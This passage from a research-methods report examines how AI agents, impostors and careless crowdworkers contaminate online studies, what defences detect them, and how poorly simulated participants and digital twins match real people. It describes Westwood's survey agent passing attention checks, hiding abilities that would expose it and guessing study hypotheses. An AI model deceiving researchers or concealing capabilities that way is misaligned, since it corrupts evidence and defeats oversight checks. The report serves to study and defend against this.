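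The models also change. Jones and colleagues had to replace GPT-4.5 with GPT-5 for their fourth experiment because OpenAI had retired the older model. As with repeated uplift trials, a change in results between studies could come from the users or from the model. Repeating the same short test every year with new participants and a fixed set of recorded AI messages would separate the two causes, although it would not test live conversation.

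## Are online participants real people giving their own answers?

New participants help only if they are real people who answer for themselves. Many of the studies on persuasion, deception and trust recruit online, where researchers rarely see who is answering. Participants may click through without reading, lie about who they are to get into a study, or paste in answers from a chatbot. Software may also complete the whole study without a person. Each of these problems distorts results differently and needs its own defence, though people often call them all "bots".

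### Careless people and impostors

Careless answers usually hide real effects, but they can also create false ones when the behaviour is rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes a 2020 survey by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that reported Americans were drinking bleach to prevent COVID-19. When other researchers tried to replicate it, they found serious problems with the data. If nobody drinks bleach but 8% of respondents answer a yes-or-no question at random, 4% will appear to drink it. A survey that asks whether a chatbot has ever encouraged someone to hurt themselves has the same weakness.

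The 8% figure is invented but realistic. Justin Sulik, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich, told the association that 5% to 10% of online data are likely to be junk, depending on the platform.

People who lie about who they are in online surveys can be mistaken for bots. In 2022, two psychologists concluded that less than 3% of their questionnaires from Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) came from humans. Leib Litman, a co-founder of the recruitment company CloudResearch, thinks most respondents who seem to be bots are people lying about where they live. His team showed pictures of objects to MTurk workers with a record of bad data, and 96% used the Indian-English names, such as "brinjal" for eggplant. The team then interviewed suspicious respondents by video, and found Facebook posts in which people traded MTurk accounts. These workers are human, but their answers would be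 meaningless in a study of how AI affects American voters.

### Westwood's synthetic respondent

In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, showed that software can now give much better answers than a careless person. He built an AI agent with two parts. One reads the survey and enters answers, imitating human reading times, mouse movements and typing mistakes. The other, a language model, chooses the answers. It gets an invented identity, including age, education, income and politics, and a record of its earlier answers so that it stays consistent.

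Westwood gave 20 attention checks to each of 300 of these invented people. The agent made ten errors in 6,000 attempts, a pass rate of 99.8%. It also hid abilities that would have given it away, declining 97.7% of the time when asked to do things that are easy for a language model but hard for most people, such as writing code in the programming language FORTRAN.

More worryingly for experimenters, the agent could often guess what a study was about. Westwood gave it an experiment on whether people are more likely to support a military strike when the target is not a democracy. In an earlier version with human participants, 50% supported striking a non-democracy and 41% supported striking a democracy. The agent's gap was 34 percentage points, compared with 9 for the human participants.

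404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys* reported that Westwood's AI agent "evaded detection 99.8 percent of the time". The experiment supports a narrower claim, because the figure covers only attention checks, which researchers designed mainly to catch inattentive people. To save time, Westwood also generated most of the answers without the part of the agent that imitates a human at a keyboard, so the figure doesn't measure how well that imitation works. He also never tested the agent in a commercial panel, where it would have needed an account, a plausible history and often an identity document.

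### Is it already happening?

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that critics have confused what AI could do to surveys with what it is doing. They distinguish between a person who uses a chatbot to help with answers, an agent that completes a survey from a link a person gives it, and an agent that operates inside a panel without human involvement. Westwood demonstrated an agent completing a survey it was given. Rothschild and colleagues say that to show online research is in danger, someone would have to show agents keeping up false identities on a monitored platform, in large enough numbers to change results.

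*Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?* (Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues, February 2026) reported suspicious reaction times from several of 39 participants recruited through Prolific. The study had only simulated bots, not confirmed ones, for comparison. A rebuttal, *Online behavioral studies are safe for now*, disputes that unusual reaction times imply bots. In another reply, Westwood and Samuel Frederick reported an audit of one platform, which used typing speed and pasting to detect AI, and called contamination "real and substantial". In their letter, Rothschild and colleagues also object that this audit was published without its questionnaire, sampling method or analysis code, and that routine countermeasures would have lowered the rate it found.

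Those are fair criticisms of the audit. Their complaint that Westwood withheld the code for his original study is less fair, since he published the code that generates the answers and withheld only the scripts that submit them. The journal that had published Westwood's work rejected the letter in May. One of the letter's authors works for Prolific, and another used to advise the company.

The same two people helped produce the largest direct measurement, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026), for which Andrew Gordon of Prolific and his colleagues collected 5,200 responses in 13 samples from ten platforms. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the team's detector flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses in 12 of the samples, but about 16% of the 400 from MTurk. The flagged responses were inconsistent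 and showed poor comprehension, like those of the simple scripted bots that have existed for decades. When the team had real AI agents take the survey, the agents did better than people on nearly every measure of quality.

Prolific paid for the study, built the detector and sells access to participants, so it benefits if researchers believe the problem is small. Westwood told Retraction Watch that he had declined an invitation to collaborate. He pointed to the company's financial stake and said nobody outside it can verify the result because Prolific has not opened its detector to other researchers.

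His objection matters because a detector that missed every good agent would also have flagged only crude bots. The evidence against this possibility is a pilot in which the detector caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. But the AI surveys came from only five agents, 25 from each, and we can infer little from the pilot about whether the detector would catch an agent built specifically to avoid detection.

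### Independent measurements

In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) published their test materials, and their study included people they had watched take the survey. They started with 12 detection tests and kept the five that caught many AI agents but hardly any of these people. The table shows how many respondents failed at least one of the five.

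| Source of participants | Number of people | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|---|
| In person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 102 | 19.6% |
| MTurk | 100 | 41.0% |

These figures are higher than Prolific's, but the two studies don't necessarily conflict. A person who pastes in text can fail the tests that Zhang and colleagues used, whereas Gordon and colleagues counted agents. They also recruited workers with high approval ratings. The difference between Prolific's 6.0% and the 2.4% of people tested in person could be due to chance.

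Zhang and colleagues also invited experts to beat the tests. Agents from six experts who had not seen the survey failed every time. A seventh expert, who knew all five tests, built an agent that passed the four it attempted and skipped the other for legal reasons. It took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for people, and cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. Westwood had estimated a cost of about five cents for his agent, which did not have to pass these tests.

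A detector is hard to trust when its workings are secret, but publishing them makes it easier to evade. Platforms could address this by letting independent researchers test their detectors in confidence.

Real participants can also use AI to help with their answers. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) studied 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly and agreed to share their chat histories and records of completed studies. The researchers looked for chats that had contributed to an answer, so they didn't have to rely on confessions or detectors. About 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but it had helped with only 1% of their 712,930 submissions, and 21 workers accounted for 64% of those assisted submissions. The rate of assisted submissions had not risen detectably in more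 than three years.

The true rate could be higher, since three-quarters of these workers also used other AI services, whose records the team did not have. It could also be lower for Prolific as a whole, where not everyone uses ChatGPT weekly. The 1% figure is an average over more than 127,000 studies. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in which 45% of Prolific participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question. One participant's answer included the words "I don’t experience confusion in the same way humans do", though copying alone does not prove AI use.

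MTurk did far worse than other platforms in every comparison. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) found AI-assisted answers from under 10% of participants on Prolific and over 80% on MTurk, in surveys with 250 people in total. Amazon permanently closed MTurk on 30 September 2026 (Amazon Mechanical Turk, *Mechanical Turk is no longer available*, 2026). These figures are now mainly a reason to be careful with older studies that used it, though some of its workers have presumably moved to other platforms.

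### What a 16% share would do to a result

If fake respondents answer the same way whichever group they are in, they dilute the measured effect by the same formula as contaminated control groups. If 16% of respondents are fake, a trial measures 84% of the true effect. A real effect of 10 points would look like 8.4, and the trial would need about 1.4 times as many participants for the same statistical power. A simulation in *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* fits this pattern. Sehgal and colleagues report that it estimated AI help with 10% of responses would shrink an effect from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations.

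Agents that guess the hypothesis exaggerate effects instead of diluting them. If 16% of respondents in the military-strike experiment were agents like Westwood's, the measured gap would be 0.84 × 9 + 0.16 × 34, or 13 points instead of 9. Westwood and Frederick projected that AI help with 4.4% of responses could inflate one result by 2.3 percentage points. Researchers can't correct a result if they know only the share of fake respondents, because they don't know whether to adjust it up or down. The crude bots that Gordon and colleagues found on MTurk probably diluted effects, but better agents might exaggerate them.

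### Why AI evaluations are more exposed

A control participant in an uplift study who consults a chatbot has received the treatment, which is a more serious problem than one bad data point from a chatbot's answer in a survey about shopping. That participant may still answer every question about themselves carefully and truthfully.

Uplift studies also have features that seem to encourage AI use. Sehgal and colleagues found more AI-assisted submissions in studies that took longer and paid more, and among workers who used ChatGPT more. About half of these submissions involved knowledge or reasoning, which uplift studies usually test. It would be too optimistic to assume that only 1% of the control group would cheat on a difficult, well-paid task.

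Higher pay also weakens the financial deterrent to using AI agents. Spending $6.23 on an agent to earn $1 loses money, but the same agent would be profitable in a study that paid $20.

When an AI agent takes part in a persuasion study, its answers measure one model's effect on another model. The agent may report a change of mind because the researchers seem to expect one. Even a few agents can distort a comparison between two persuasive models. Suppose 1% of participants are agents, and their reported opinions shift 50 points more with one model than with the other. That adds half a point to the measured difference between the models, and the large persuasion studies are designed to detect differences of about one point. Recruiting more people from the same source wouldn't reduce this error, because the share of agents would stay the same.

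In contests between AI and human persuaders, some of the humans may paste in a chatbot's arguments if they work at home for a prize, and the study would then underestimate AI's advantage over people. In studies of over-reliance on AI, a participant who checks the adviser's answers with another chatbot will seem unusually good at spotting mistakes.

Suspicion of AI can change participants' behaviour even when nobody cheats. Rilla and colleagues point out that participants who expect to meet AI may cooperate less, trust less or reveal less, whether or not their partner is a person. This could affect any experiment that doesn't tell people whether they are talking to a human. Stricter checks may increase the suspicion by reminding participants of AI.

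### What the defences catch and whom they exclude

No single defence deals with all four problems. The table compares the main defences, based partly on tests by Zhang and colleagues and on drawbacks described by Westwood and by Rilla and colleagues.

| Defence | Catches | Misses | May exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention checks | Careless people, simple bots | Good AI agents | People who struggle with reading or the language |
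| Identity document matched to a selfie | False identities, duplicate accounts | A verified person who uses AI | People without documents or who want anonymity |
| Hidden instructions that only software reads | Many AI agents | People who consult a chatbot on a phone | Blind people whose screen readers may read them aloud |
| Typing patterns | Pasted text, most agents | Chatbot answers retyped by hand | People who dictate their answers |
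| Live voice or video | Agents, many impostors | Some discreet use of AI | People without a camera or a private room |
| Supervised session in person | Nearly everything | Very little | People who live far away or can't travel |

Identity checks help against impostors and make it harder to run hundreds of agents at once. CloudResearch requires a government document and a matching selfie on its Connect platform. But the check happens before a study starts, so it can't show who, or what, answers the questions. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, nearly 11% of Connect respondents still failed a test.

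Typing patterns, a behavioural signal recorded as participants answer, were the most effective test Zhang and colleagues tried. The test flagged every commercial agent that worked alone and none of the people they watched. Detection was less reliable when a person helped an agent, and the test flagged one such combination only two-thirds of the time. It also cannot be used on questions that people answer with a click. Sehgal and colleagues found that about half of assisted submissions involved a choice, a rating or another short fixed answer, which Prolific's detector for AI-written text does not cover.

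Harder puzzles are a poor alternative. Several of the tests that Zhang and colleagues rejected flagged more than 16% of the people the researchers had watched, so a researcher without a human baseline could mistake people who found a question difficult for bots. Westwood warns that such tests tend to remove people with less education and non-native speakers. An evaluation of whether AI misleads people needs to include these groups, since they may be among the people AI misleads most.

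When AI agents are rare, even a good test for them excludes mostly real people. Suppose a test catches every agent and wrongly flags 2.4% of people. In a sample of 1,000 with ten agents, it flags all ten and about 24 people, so about seven in ten exclusions are mistakes. With 160 agents, it flags all 160 and about 20 people, so about one in nine exclusions is a mistake. Researchers should therefore report their results with and without the flagged participants.

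Researchers should also run the tests before random assignment. Participants in the AI group of an uplift study are supposed to use a chatbot, and many will paste in its text. A typing test during the task would remove them but almost nobody in the control group, so the groups would no longer be comparable.

Xu and Malkin tried asking participants not to use AI and disabling copy and paste. These measures reduced AI use but did not always improve the data, perhaps because participants who wanted to avoid the work still did.

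Platforms could do more than individual researchers, because a few workers account for most AI-assisted submissions. In the study by Sehgal and colleagues, excluding the 21 heaviest AI users would have reduced the share of assisted submissions from 1% to 0.4%. A platform can spot such workers across many studies, whereas each researcher sees them once. Workers currently have little reason to stop. Researchers paid for all 60 of the assisted submissions that had a payment decision and came from studies whose instructions clearly banned AI.

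For an uplift study, supervised sessions are worth their cost. A persuasion study with thousands of participants can't supervise everyone, but its researchers could test a few hundred people in person alongside the online sample. If the two groups respond very differently, either the data from one group is flawed or the groups contain different kinds of people.

Cheap samples can also end up costing more once poor respondents are excluded. Bradley (2026), in *The AI agent debate in online research*, puts the cost per good respondent at $8.26 on platforms that manage their own participants and $74.43 on marketplaces that resell access to other companies' panels. Phelim Bradley runs Prolific, one of the platforms that did well in this comparison. The figures also depend on where the researchers set the quality threshold, but the advice to compare prices after exclusions is sound.

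### How far do crowdworkers resemble the public?

Genuine, attentive crowdworkers can still differ from the people an evaluator wants to learn about. The 408 workers who shared their records with Sehgal and colleagues had completed an average of about 1,750 studies in a little over three years. Someone with that much practice has probably seen many attention checks, cover stories and debriefings, and may be harder to deceive than an ordinary chatbot user. These workers were all regular ChatGPT users and may be more active than most crowdworkers, but the team's separate survey of 2,500 workers also included few newcomers.

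The pool of online participants is also too small for the largest experiments. Sehgal and colleagues counted 53,504 active Prolific workers in the UK, fewer than the 76,977 people in the large British persuasion study. Experiments of that size have to use several suppliers or test some people more than once. As more teams study AI persuasion, a growing share of their participants will have argued with a persuasive chatbot before.

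Crowdworkers are also familiar with AI. About 63% of the 2,500 workers said they used ChatGPT at least weekly. The team recruited them without regard to AI use but compared them only with other Prolific workers, so the figure doesn't show how their AI use differs from the public's. Any difference could matter a great deal for studies of trust. Suppose wrong advice from a chatbot misleads 30% of weekly users and 50% of everyone else. It would then mislead about 37% of a sample like this one, but 45% of a population in which only a quarter of people used AI weekly. If experience instead made people more trusting, the sample would overstate the danger.

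Matching a sample to the census by age, sex and education doesn't ensure that it matches the public's experience with AI, because two people of the same age and education can differ greatly in that experience. Researchers can ask participants how often they use AI, report results separately for frequent and infrequent users, and weight the groups to match the public if a good national survey of AI use exists. But weighting can't represent people who are missing from the sample, such as those who never go online, and it gives a lot of influence to the few inexperienced users who signed up.

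## How closely do simulated participants match people?

Westwood built his survey agent to show how easily AI could corrupt online research, but other researchers openly use much the same technique to create simulated participants, which don't get tired or drop out. His agent got the direction of the military-strike result right but greatly exaggerated its size, which is a common problem with simulated participants.

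### Three ways to build a simulated participant

The simplest method is to give a model a demographic profile, such as a 45-year-old woman from Ohio who went to college and votes Democrat, and then ask it the question. Researchers can take the profiles from census data, so running the model is almost the only expense.

The second method gives the model much more information about one real person, and researchers often call the resulting simulation a "digital twin". In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) paid 1,052 American adults $60 each to complete a two-hour interview with an AI interviewer and a set of surveys and experiments. They then put each person's interview transcript, survey answers or both into the prompt. In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) used only past answers, which they collected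 by asking over 2,000 people more than 500 questions.

Shorter profiles may be enough. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each interview, the share of survey answers the simulation predicted correctly fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. But researchers can build twins only of people who agree to answer questions for hours. Of the people Park and colleagues recruited, 2.3% had not finished high school, compared with a target of 10.6%, and the simulated sample has the same gap.

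The third method is to train a model on human experimental data. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, used 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. On studies the model had not seen, training brought its predictions 36% closer to the human responses. The method requires computing power, a model that researchers can retrain and a large archive of experiments. Researchers can also train a model on some people's answers to a question and use it to predict how others would answer. That tends to be more accurate, but researchers must first ask people the question, which removes much of the reason for simulating them.

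### What counts as a match?

Researchers can compare simulated participants with people on average answers, the spread of answers, individual answers or treatment effects. A simulation can do well on one of these and badly on another.

Suppose researchers want to know whether a warning makes people trust a chatbot less. Eight people rate their trust from 0 to 100, four of them after reading the warning, and the researchers simulate all eight.

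| | People | Their simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings without a warning | 20, 40, 60, 80 | 45, 50, 50, 55 |
| Ratings after a warning | 15, 35, 55, 75 | 30, 35, 35, 40 |
| Average without a warning | 50 | 50 |
| Standard deviation in each group | 25.8 | 4.1 |
| Effect of the warning | −5 | −15 |

Without a warning, the simulated and human averages are the same. But the simulation misses the people who trust the chatbot most and least, and it triples the effect of the warning. Researchers often divide an effect by the standard deviation to compare studies that use different scales. By that measure, the simulated effect is 19 times too large, because the simulated answers also vary too little.

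One way to score individual answers is:

accuracy = 1 − (average gap between person and simulation ÷ length of the scale)

In the group without a warning, the gaps are 25, 10, 10 and 25 points, so accuracy is 82.5%. A simulation that answered 50 for everyone would score 80%, only slightly less. The other common score is the correlation between people's answers and their simulations' answers, which measures how well the simulation distinguishes between people. Here it is 0.95, close to the maximum of 1, even though the simulation gets the effect badly wrong.

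### Predicting the results of 70 experiments

The best-known evidence for simulation concerns treatment effects. In *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) collected 70 preregistered survey experiments from the United States, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. They had GPT-4 simulate the answers of a representative sample of Americans in each condition, then compared the simulated effects with the real ones.

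GPT-4's predicted effects correlated strongly with the measured ones, and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. An earlier version of the study, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues' *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, gives a correlation of 0.85. GPT-4 could not have remembered all the results, because the correlation stayed high for studies that had not been published or posted before its training data ended. In 15 "megastudies", which test many treatments at once, the correlations were lower but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasters.

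Predicted effects can correlate highly with the true effects and still be the wrong size. If every prediction were exactly twice the true effect, the correlation would be a perfect 1. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes in a commentary that GPT-4's estimates were about twice the true size.

That error matters when researchers use a simulation to plan a trial. Detecting a true effect of 0.2 standard deviations with 80% power takes about 390 people per group. If a simulation predicts 0.4, the same calculation gives about 100, and a trial of that size would have a 29% chance of detecting the real effect. Active Site's laboratory trial was too small for a similar reason, because its pilots had made the tasks look easier than they were.

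These experiments mostly tested how Americans respond to text. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, correctly predicted the results of 78% of 276 experiments in real-world settings. Their method was less accurate on experiments involving ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. The 276 experiments came from well-known economics papers, some of which the model may have seen in training.

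### Simulating 1,052 interviewed people

Park and colleagues tested whether richer information helps a model predict individuals. They have since rerun their simulations with a recent model, Claude Opus 5.5. The table shows how often each method in the rerun picked the same answer as the real person on questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour.

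| Method | Same answer as the person |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographic profile | 60.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Model trained on other participants' answers, given both | 75.2% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

Simulations given only a demographic profile predicted people's answers barely better than assuming everyone gave the most common answer. Adding the interview and survey answers closed about two-thirds of the gap between that accuracy and how consistently people repeated their own answers.

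Researchers often report accuracy as a share of that consistency, which can make a simulation sound better than it is. By this measure, the combined simulation scores 92%, and Toubia and colleagues report 87% for their twins. But giving everyone the most common answer would score 75%.

Richer information about people did not help simulations predict their choices about money. In five economic games with real payments, no prompted simulation predicted people's choices clearly better than assuming everyone made the average choice. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how they act when money or reputation is involved. After designing the study and collecting the data, three of the researchers founded a company that sells simulations of human behaviour.

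### Digital twins on new questions

The earlier evidence had been discouraging. Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, gave ChatGPT demographic profiles and asked it how warmly it felt towards various social and political groups. On average, its answers were close to those in a large American survey, but they varied less from person to person than the survey's did. Small changes in the prompt's wording altered the results, as did repeating the same prompt three months later.

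Digital twins were supposed to add the missing variety. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested whether they did. They invited people from the *Twin-2K-500* panel to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects from privacy to hiring algorithms, and had each person's twin answer the same questions.

| What the simulation used | Accuracy | Correlation with people |
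|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| The same prompt for everyone | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Demographic profile | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Everything in the person's record | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Twins given more than 500 of a person's answers were not significantly more accurate than twins given only 14 demographic facts. The extra answers helped the twins tell people apart, but the correlation was still weak, at 0.20. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 94% of outcomes. Their average answers were off by about a third of a standard deviation, which Peng and colleagues compare to the error from surveying about ten people.

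The twins' answers were also stereotyped. They were closer to the answers of simulations given only a person's demographics than to the person's own answers. The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.

Some of the errors would matter particularly in research on AI. The twins were more accepting of algorithmic hiring than the real people were, and thought targeted advertising intruded less on their privacy. They also showed near-perfect knowledge on questions where people made mistakes. A researcher who asked such twins whether people accept an AI system, or notice its errors, would probably get too reassuring an answer.

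The correlation is low partly because people are hard to predict. Peng and colleagues also trained a conventional statistical model on human answers to each new question, and its correlation stayed below 0.29 even with 650 people's answers. The twins did as well as such a model trained on about 180 people, without anyone having to answer the new question first. This makes them useful when a rough ranking of people is enough.

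The twins' results look much worse than Park and colleagues' results, but the tests were different. Park and colleagues predicted answers to standard survey questions, partly from the same people's answers to other questions in the same survey. Peng and colleagues tested the twins on new studies, some with material nobody had used before. Predicting how people will react to a new AI system is more like the second test.

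### What have newer models improved?

Park and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 to measure several known distortions. The table compares simulations built from demographic profiles with those built from interviews and surveys.

| Measure | Demographic profile | Interview and survey | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in average answers (standard deviations) | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Spread of answers, relative to people | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
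| Correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Size of experimental effects, relative to people | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |

Interviews and surveys removed about half of each distortion. The difference in accuracy between the best- and worst-predicted political groups also fell, from 7.9 percentage points to 5.2, no larger than the difference in how consistent the groups were with themselves. But an effect 4.9 times too large still cannot be used to decide whether the real effect is big enough to worry about. The 4.9 estimate is also imprecise, because it comes from only five published experiments.

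The improvement came mainly from better information about each person. A newer model given the same demographic profile isn't always more realistic. Park and colleagues found that the older GPT-4o narrowed the spread of answers less than Opus 5.5 did. When Peng and colleagues tried other models, including Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-4.1 still gave the best overall results, with its temperature (which controls how random its answers are) set to zero.

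Other tests from 2026 are mostly unfavourable. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026), from the American polling organisation Pew Research Center, reports that digital twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. A companion chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, adds that the twins exaggerated differences between groups and made some answers look almost universal. Ashokkumar and colleagues, by contrast, found slightly better accuracy for white and Republican samples, so researchers can't assume that the bias is always in the same direction.

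Elections provide a test that no model can have memorised. In Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, simulated polls in 14 races did somewhat worse than polling averages from the same day, missing the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points compared with 6.4. Both figures are root-mean-square errors, which give extra weight to large misses. With only 14 races, the difference could be chance, and Verasight has an interest in the result because it sells surveys of real people.

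A simulation can also be consistent without being right. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), a post on a research group's blog, describes a study that repeated a survey about plant-based meat in three weekly waves. The researchers generated 21 simulated samples with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini and compared them with three human samples. The simulated samples became good at reproducing their own earlier results, but not as good at matching people. Getting the same answer from repeated simulations is therefore weak evidence that people would give that answer.

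### Why success on old studies may not carry over

Many researchers first show that a simulation reproduces some human results, then trust it on questions where no human data exist. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, call this "validate-then-simulate" and argue that it can't support firm conclusions about people.

Their first objection is that a model may match the results of old studies because it recalls them from its training data, which it can't do for a study that nobody has run. Peng and colleagues saw a probable example with the default effect, people's tendency to stick with a preselected option. The twins showed a strong effect in a classic version of the experiment but none in a new version. To rule out recall, researchers need either a model whose training data is public or studies newer than the model. Developers of the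 largest commercial models, which tend to imitate people best, usually keep their training data secret. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 comparisons between people and language models, only one of which tested the model on new scenarios against human predictions.

Their second objection would hold even if the model had memorised nothing. A simulation's errors can be small on average but still distort a comparison if they differ between the groups. Suppose access to a chatbot raises people's average test score by 4 points. If a simulation scores people with the chatbot 3 points too high and people without it 3 points too low, its average error is zero, but the estimated effect is 10 points. In one demonstration that Hullman and colleagues cite, a model labelled data with 90% accuracy, yet 95% confidence intervals built on those labels contained the true value only about 40% of the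 time.

Researchers would have to show that the errors don't distort the comparison they care about. To do that, they would need human answers to the new question, and then they would no longer have to rely on the simulation alone.

Simulated participants can also produce false positives. Hullman and colleagues describe a replication of 156 psychology and management experiments in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. But the models also found significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. If one model had both rates, a positive result would be little evidence of an effect in people, because the model would be about as likely to produce it whether or not people showed the effect. Some of the human studies may have been too small to detect a real effect, so the true rate of false positives could be lower.

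Researchers can partly address the first objection by listing every scenario they care about, such as all combinations of stakes, rounds and players in a trust game, and testing people on a random sample of them. The simulation's accuracy on that sample is a fair estimate of its accuracy on the whole list, even if the model has memorised some of it. But the estimate covers only the scenarios on the list, and accurate answers can still give a wrong treatment effect. Hullman and colleagues prefer to combine a simulation with human data on the same question and statistically correct the simulated results.

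*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) acknowledges the same limit in its own tests, which used studies with known results. It also notes that its efficiency estimates leave out the resources originally used to collect people's profiles. Building a twin could take more interviews than it saves.

### Choosing among hundreds of settings

Researchers who run a simulation must choose a model, a temperature, the wording of the prompt, the format of the profiles and the order of the answer options. Four models, three temperatures, five prompts and two orders already make 120 versions of the same study. If a researcher tries many of them and reports only the best result, that result may be due to chance. An AI company that wanted to show its chatbot was not manipulative could publish only the version in which simulated users resisted best, without falsifying any result.

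Researchers can manipulate human studies too, but recruiting another sample takes money and time and usually leaves records, whereas rerunning a simulation takes minutes and may leave no trace. Statistically significant results from a simulation may also be wrong about people. Simulating 100,000 participants produces a very narrow confidence interval, but that interval is around the model's answer, which may be far from the human one.

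*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) shows that even an honest attempt to find the most realistic settings can backfire. Li and Ji simulated 59,508 people from 62 countries in an experiment with 11 messages and exercises about climate change. Before estimating the effects, they chose between prompts by how well they reproduced the control group's answers, as a researcher without treatment-group results would have to do.

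The prompt that best matched individual answers in all three models tested gave the model examples of answers from similar people. However, it made the estimated treatment effects less accurate in eight of nine comparisons. In the worst case, the error in Claude 3 Haiku's estimate of how much the messages changed people's actions rose from 8.4 to 44.2 percentage points. A prompt that told the model to reason from a psychological theory made the estimated effects more accurate in eight of nine comparisons, but the check on the control group did not consistently favour it.

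One error was that the models linked attitudes and actions too closely. In the human data, the correlation between people's belief in climate change and their actions was 0.11. In GPT-4o-mini's simulations, it was between 0.39 and 0.75, depending on the prompt. A simulated persuasion study could therefore make a change of opinion look like a change in behaviour, although the British petition experiments found that one can happen without the other.

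Li and Ji used small, older models, so current models may make errors of a different size. Their reason for caution still applies, because simulated answers can match people's answers within each group and still get the difference between groups wrong.

Researchers could limit the problem by fixing all settings in advance and reporting every version they run. Current practice is uneven. Park and colleagues preregistered their core analyses, but not the combined simulation that performed best or the measures of distortion. However, they chose their final prompt and reasoning settings using only 64 participants, from options that had performed about equally well, so they had little room to pick a flattering result.

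### The case for pilots and design checks

Defenders of simulation mostly stop short of claiming that it can replace people. In Stanford HAI's *Social Science Moves In Silico*, the researcher Jacy Reese Anthis argues that, because technology and society change quickly, "we need social science tools like simulations that can keep pace". This argument is somewhat persuasive in AI safety, where a human trial can take longer than the time between two model releases.

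Simulation makes most sense where a mistake would do little harm and people will check the result. Suppose a team has 20 versions of a warning about chatbot errors but can test only five with human participants. It could simulate all 20 and test the five most promising. Even if the simulation doubled every effect, the order would stay the same. The team might still discard the best warning, because the simulation's ranking would be less reliable where the true effects were small and close together. Including one or two low-ranked versions in the human trial would help show how often that happens.

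Ashokkumar and colleagues found that combining the model's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone. That is a good reason to use simulations to inform people's choice of treatments, not to replace it. The ability to predict a treatment's effects can also be used to do harm. Bickley describes a test of whether GPT-4 could identify the social media posts most likely to reduce people's willingness to get vaccinated. A model that refuses to write such posts might still rank them by their likely effect.

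A simulation may also help when its answers are wrong. *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS* (Hazra, Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that finds faults in a study before anyone recruits participants. It creates 50 simulated people with varied backgrounds, has them reason through each question, and looks for questions they interpret differently. The simulated people don't need to answer as real people would for the tool to reveal an ambiguous question.

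For example, one draft survey asked how often people had encountered online content made or altered with AI. Some simulated participants answered "rarely" because they doubted they could recognise such content, while others answered "often" because they thought they were good at spotting it. The question didn't separate how much AI content people see from how much they notice. The tool suggested asking how often they had encountered content they *believed* was made with AI.

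Hazra and colleagues found that their tool produced more new and better criticisms than human pilots did, for a similar or smaller budget. Twelve experienced researchers who tried it on their own studies said it saved time, and its criticisms often matched problems that had otherwise been found only through human pilots or extra interviews. This is limited evidence that the tool leads to better studies, because the sample was small and the tool's developers ran the test. But using the tool carries little risk, since researchers can read each criticism and ignore the bad ones.

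## What evidence is lost when the users are simulated?

Simulated people can find faults in a questionnaire, but safety testers more often have them play users who talk with the AI system under test. A conversation is harder to imitate than a survey answer because the system responds to whatever the simulated user writes. One unusually clear opening message can improve every reply that follows.

### Where testers already use them

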